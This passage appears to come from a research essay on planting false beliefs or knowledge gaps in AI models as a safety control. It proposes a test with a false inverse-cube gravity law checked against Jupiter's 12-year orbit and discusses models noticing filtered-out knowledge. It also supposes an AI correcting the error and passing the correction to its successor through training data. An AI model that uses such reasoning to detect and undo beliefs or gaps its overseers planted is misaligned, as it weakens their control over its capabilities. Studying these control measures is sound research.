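In these cases, better reasoning made the planted beliefs more influential instead of exposing them. But those beliefs were about the private preferences of graders and executives, which a model has almost no way to check. A strong reasoner can correct a false belief only if it has something to check the belief against. The o3 experiment is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerned a falsehood that contradicts the system's own general method.

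### What would count as noticing?

A planted belief about physics would make a clearer test. Suppose researchers train a model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Under the true law, the time a planet takes to go round the Sun grows in proportion to $r^{3/2}$, where $r$ is its distance from the Sun. Under the false law, it would grow in proportion to $r^2$. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last

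$$5.2^{3/2} \approx 11.9 \text{ Earth years}, \qquad \text{or, under the false law,} \qquad 5.2^2 \approx 27 \text{ Earth years}.$$

The training data of nearly every language model includes the fact that Jupiter's year lasts about 12 Earth years. The researchers could ask the model to calculate that length from the law it believes, and see how it responds to the result.

| What the model does | What this suggests |
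|---|---|
| Calculates 27 and accepts it | The false belief has spread and displaced a true one |
| States the false law but gives 12 | The false belief is in a compartment |
| Points out that 27 and 12 conflict | It has noticed a problem |
| Traces the conflict to the law and drops it | It has corrected the belief, at least for now |

The second response needs a follow-up question, because the model may have remembered the number 12 without calculating it. The researchers could ask about an imaginary planet, since no book gives the length of its year. If it is four times as far from its star as another planet, its year should be 8 times as long under the true law and 16 times as long under the false one.

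Researchers would also need an unaltered model for comparison. If they ask "Could any of your beliefs about physics be wrong?", a cautious model may express doubts about everything. If the altered model questions the law of gravity in 30% of conversations and the unaltered one does so in 25%, only 5 percentage points could be due to noticing the planted error. It would be much better evidence if the altered model raised the conflict without a hint, while doing another task.

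Missing knowledge is harder to notice than a false belief because it produces no contradiction. The filtered model that called bone cysts a type of bacteria gave an answer that sounded right instead of reporting that it had never been trained on medical text. Researchers could test whether a model detects such a gap by having it predict its own scores in many subjects. If it predicted low scores in the filtered subject and high scores in neighbouring ones, it would have roughly located the gap, even if it couldn't fill it.

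### From noticing to correcting

A model that notices an error may not correct it for long. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out in one conversation is gone in the next unless the software saves it. It could work out the true law of gravity repeatedly and still begin each new conversation believing the false one. Agents that keep notes can retain the correction, and an AI that helps prepare training data for its successor could pass it on permanently.

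Whether a system would use such an opportunity also depends on its aims. A capable planner has a reason to fix an error that spoils its plans, but much less reason to investigate a subject that makes no difference to its work. Yudkowsky's protein engineer might know that it was poor at manipulation and do nothing about it, as long as nothing it wanted depended on manipulating anyone. A planted gap is therefore safest where the system doesn't need the missing ability and doesn't come across it while doing something else.

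An experiment could test this by planting the same error in two copies of an agent and giving each a different long job. Only one of the jobs would require the agent to find and fix the error to succeed. The experiments on o3 and Llama don't answer the question, because they mostly tested what models say or do in short exchanges, where a false belief has no consequences for them.
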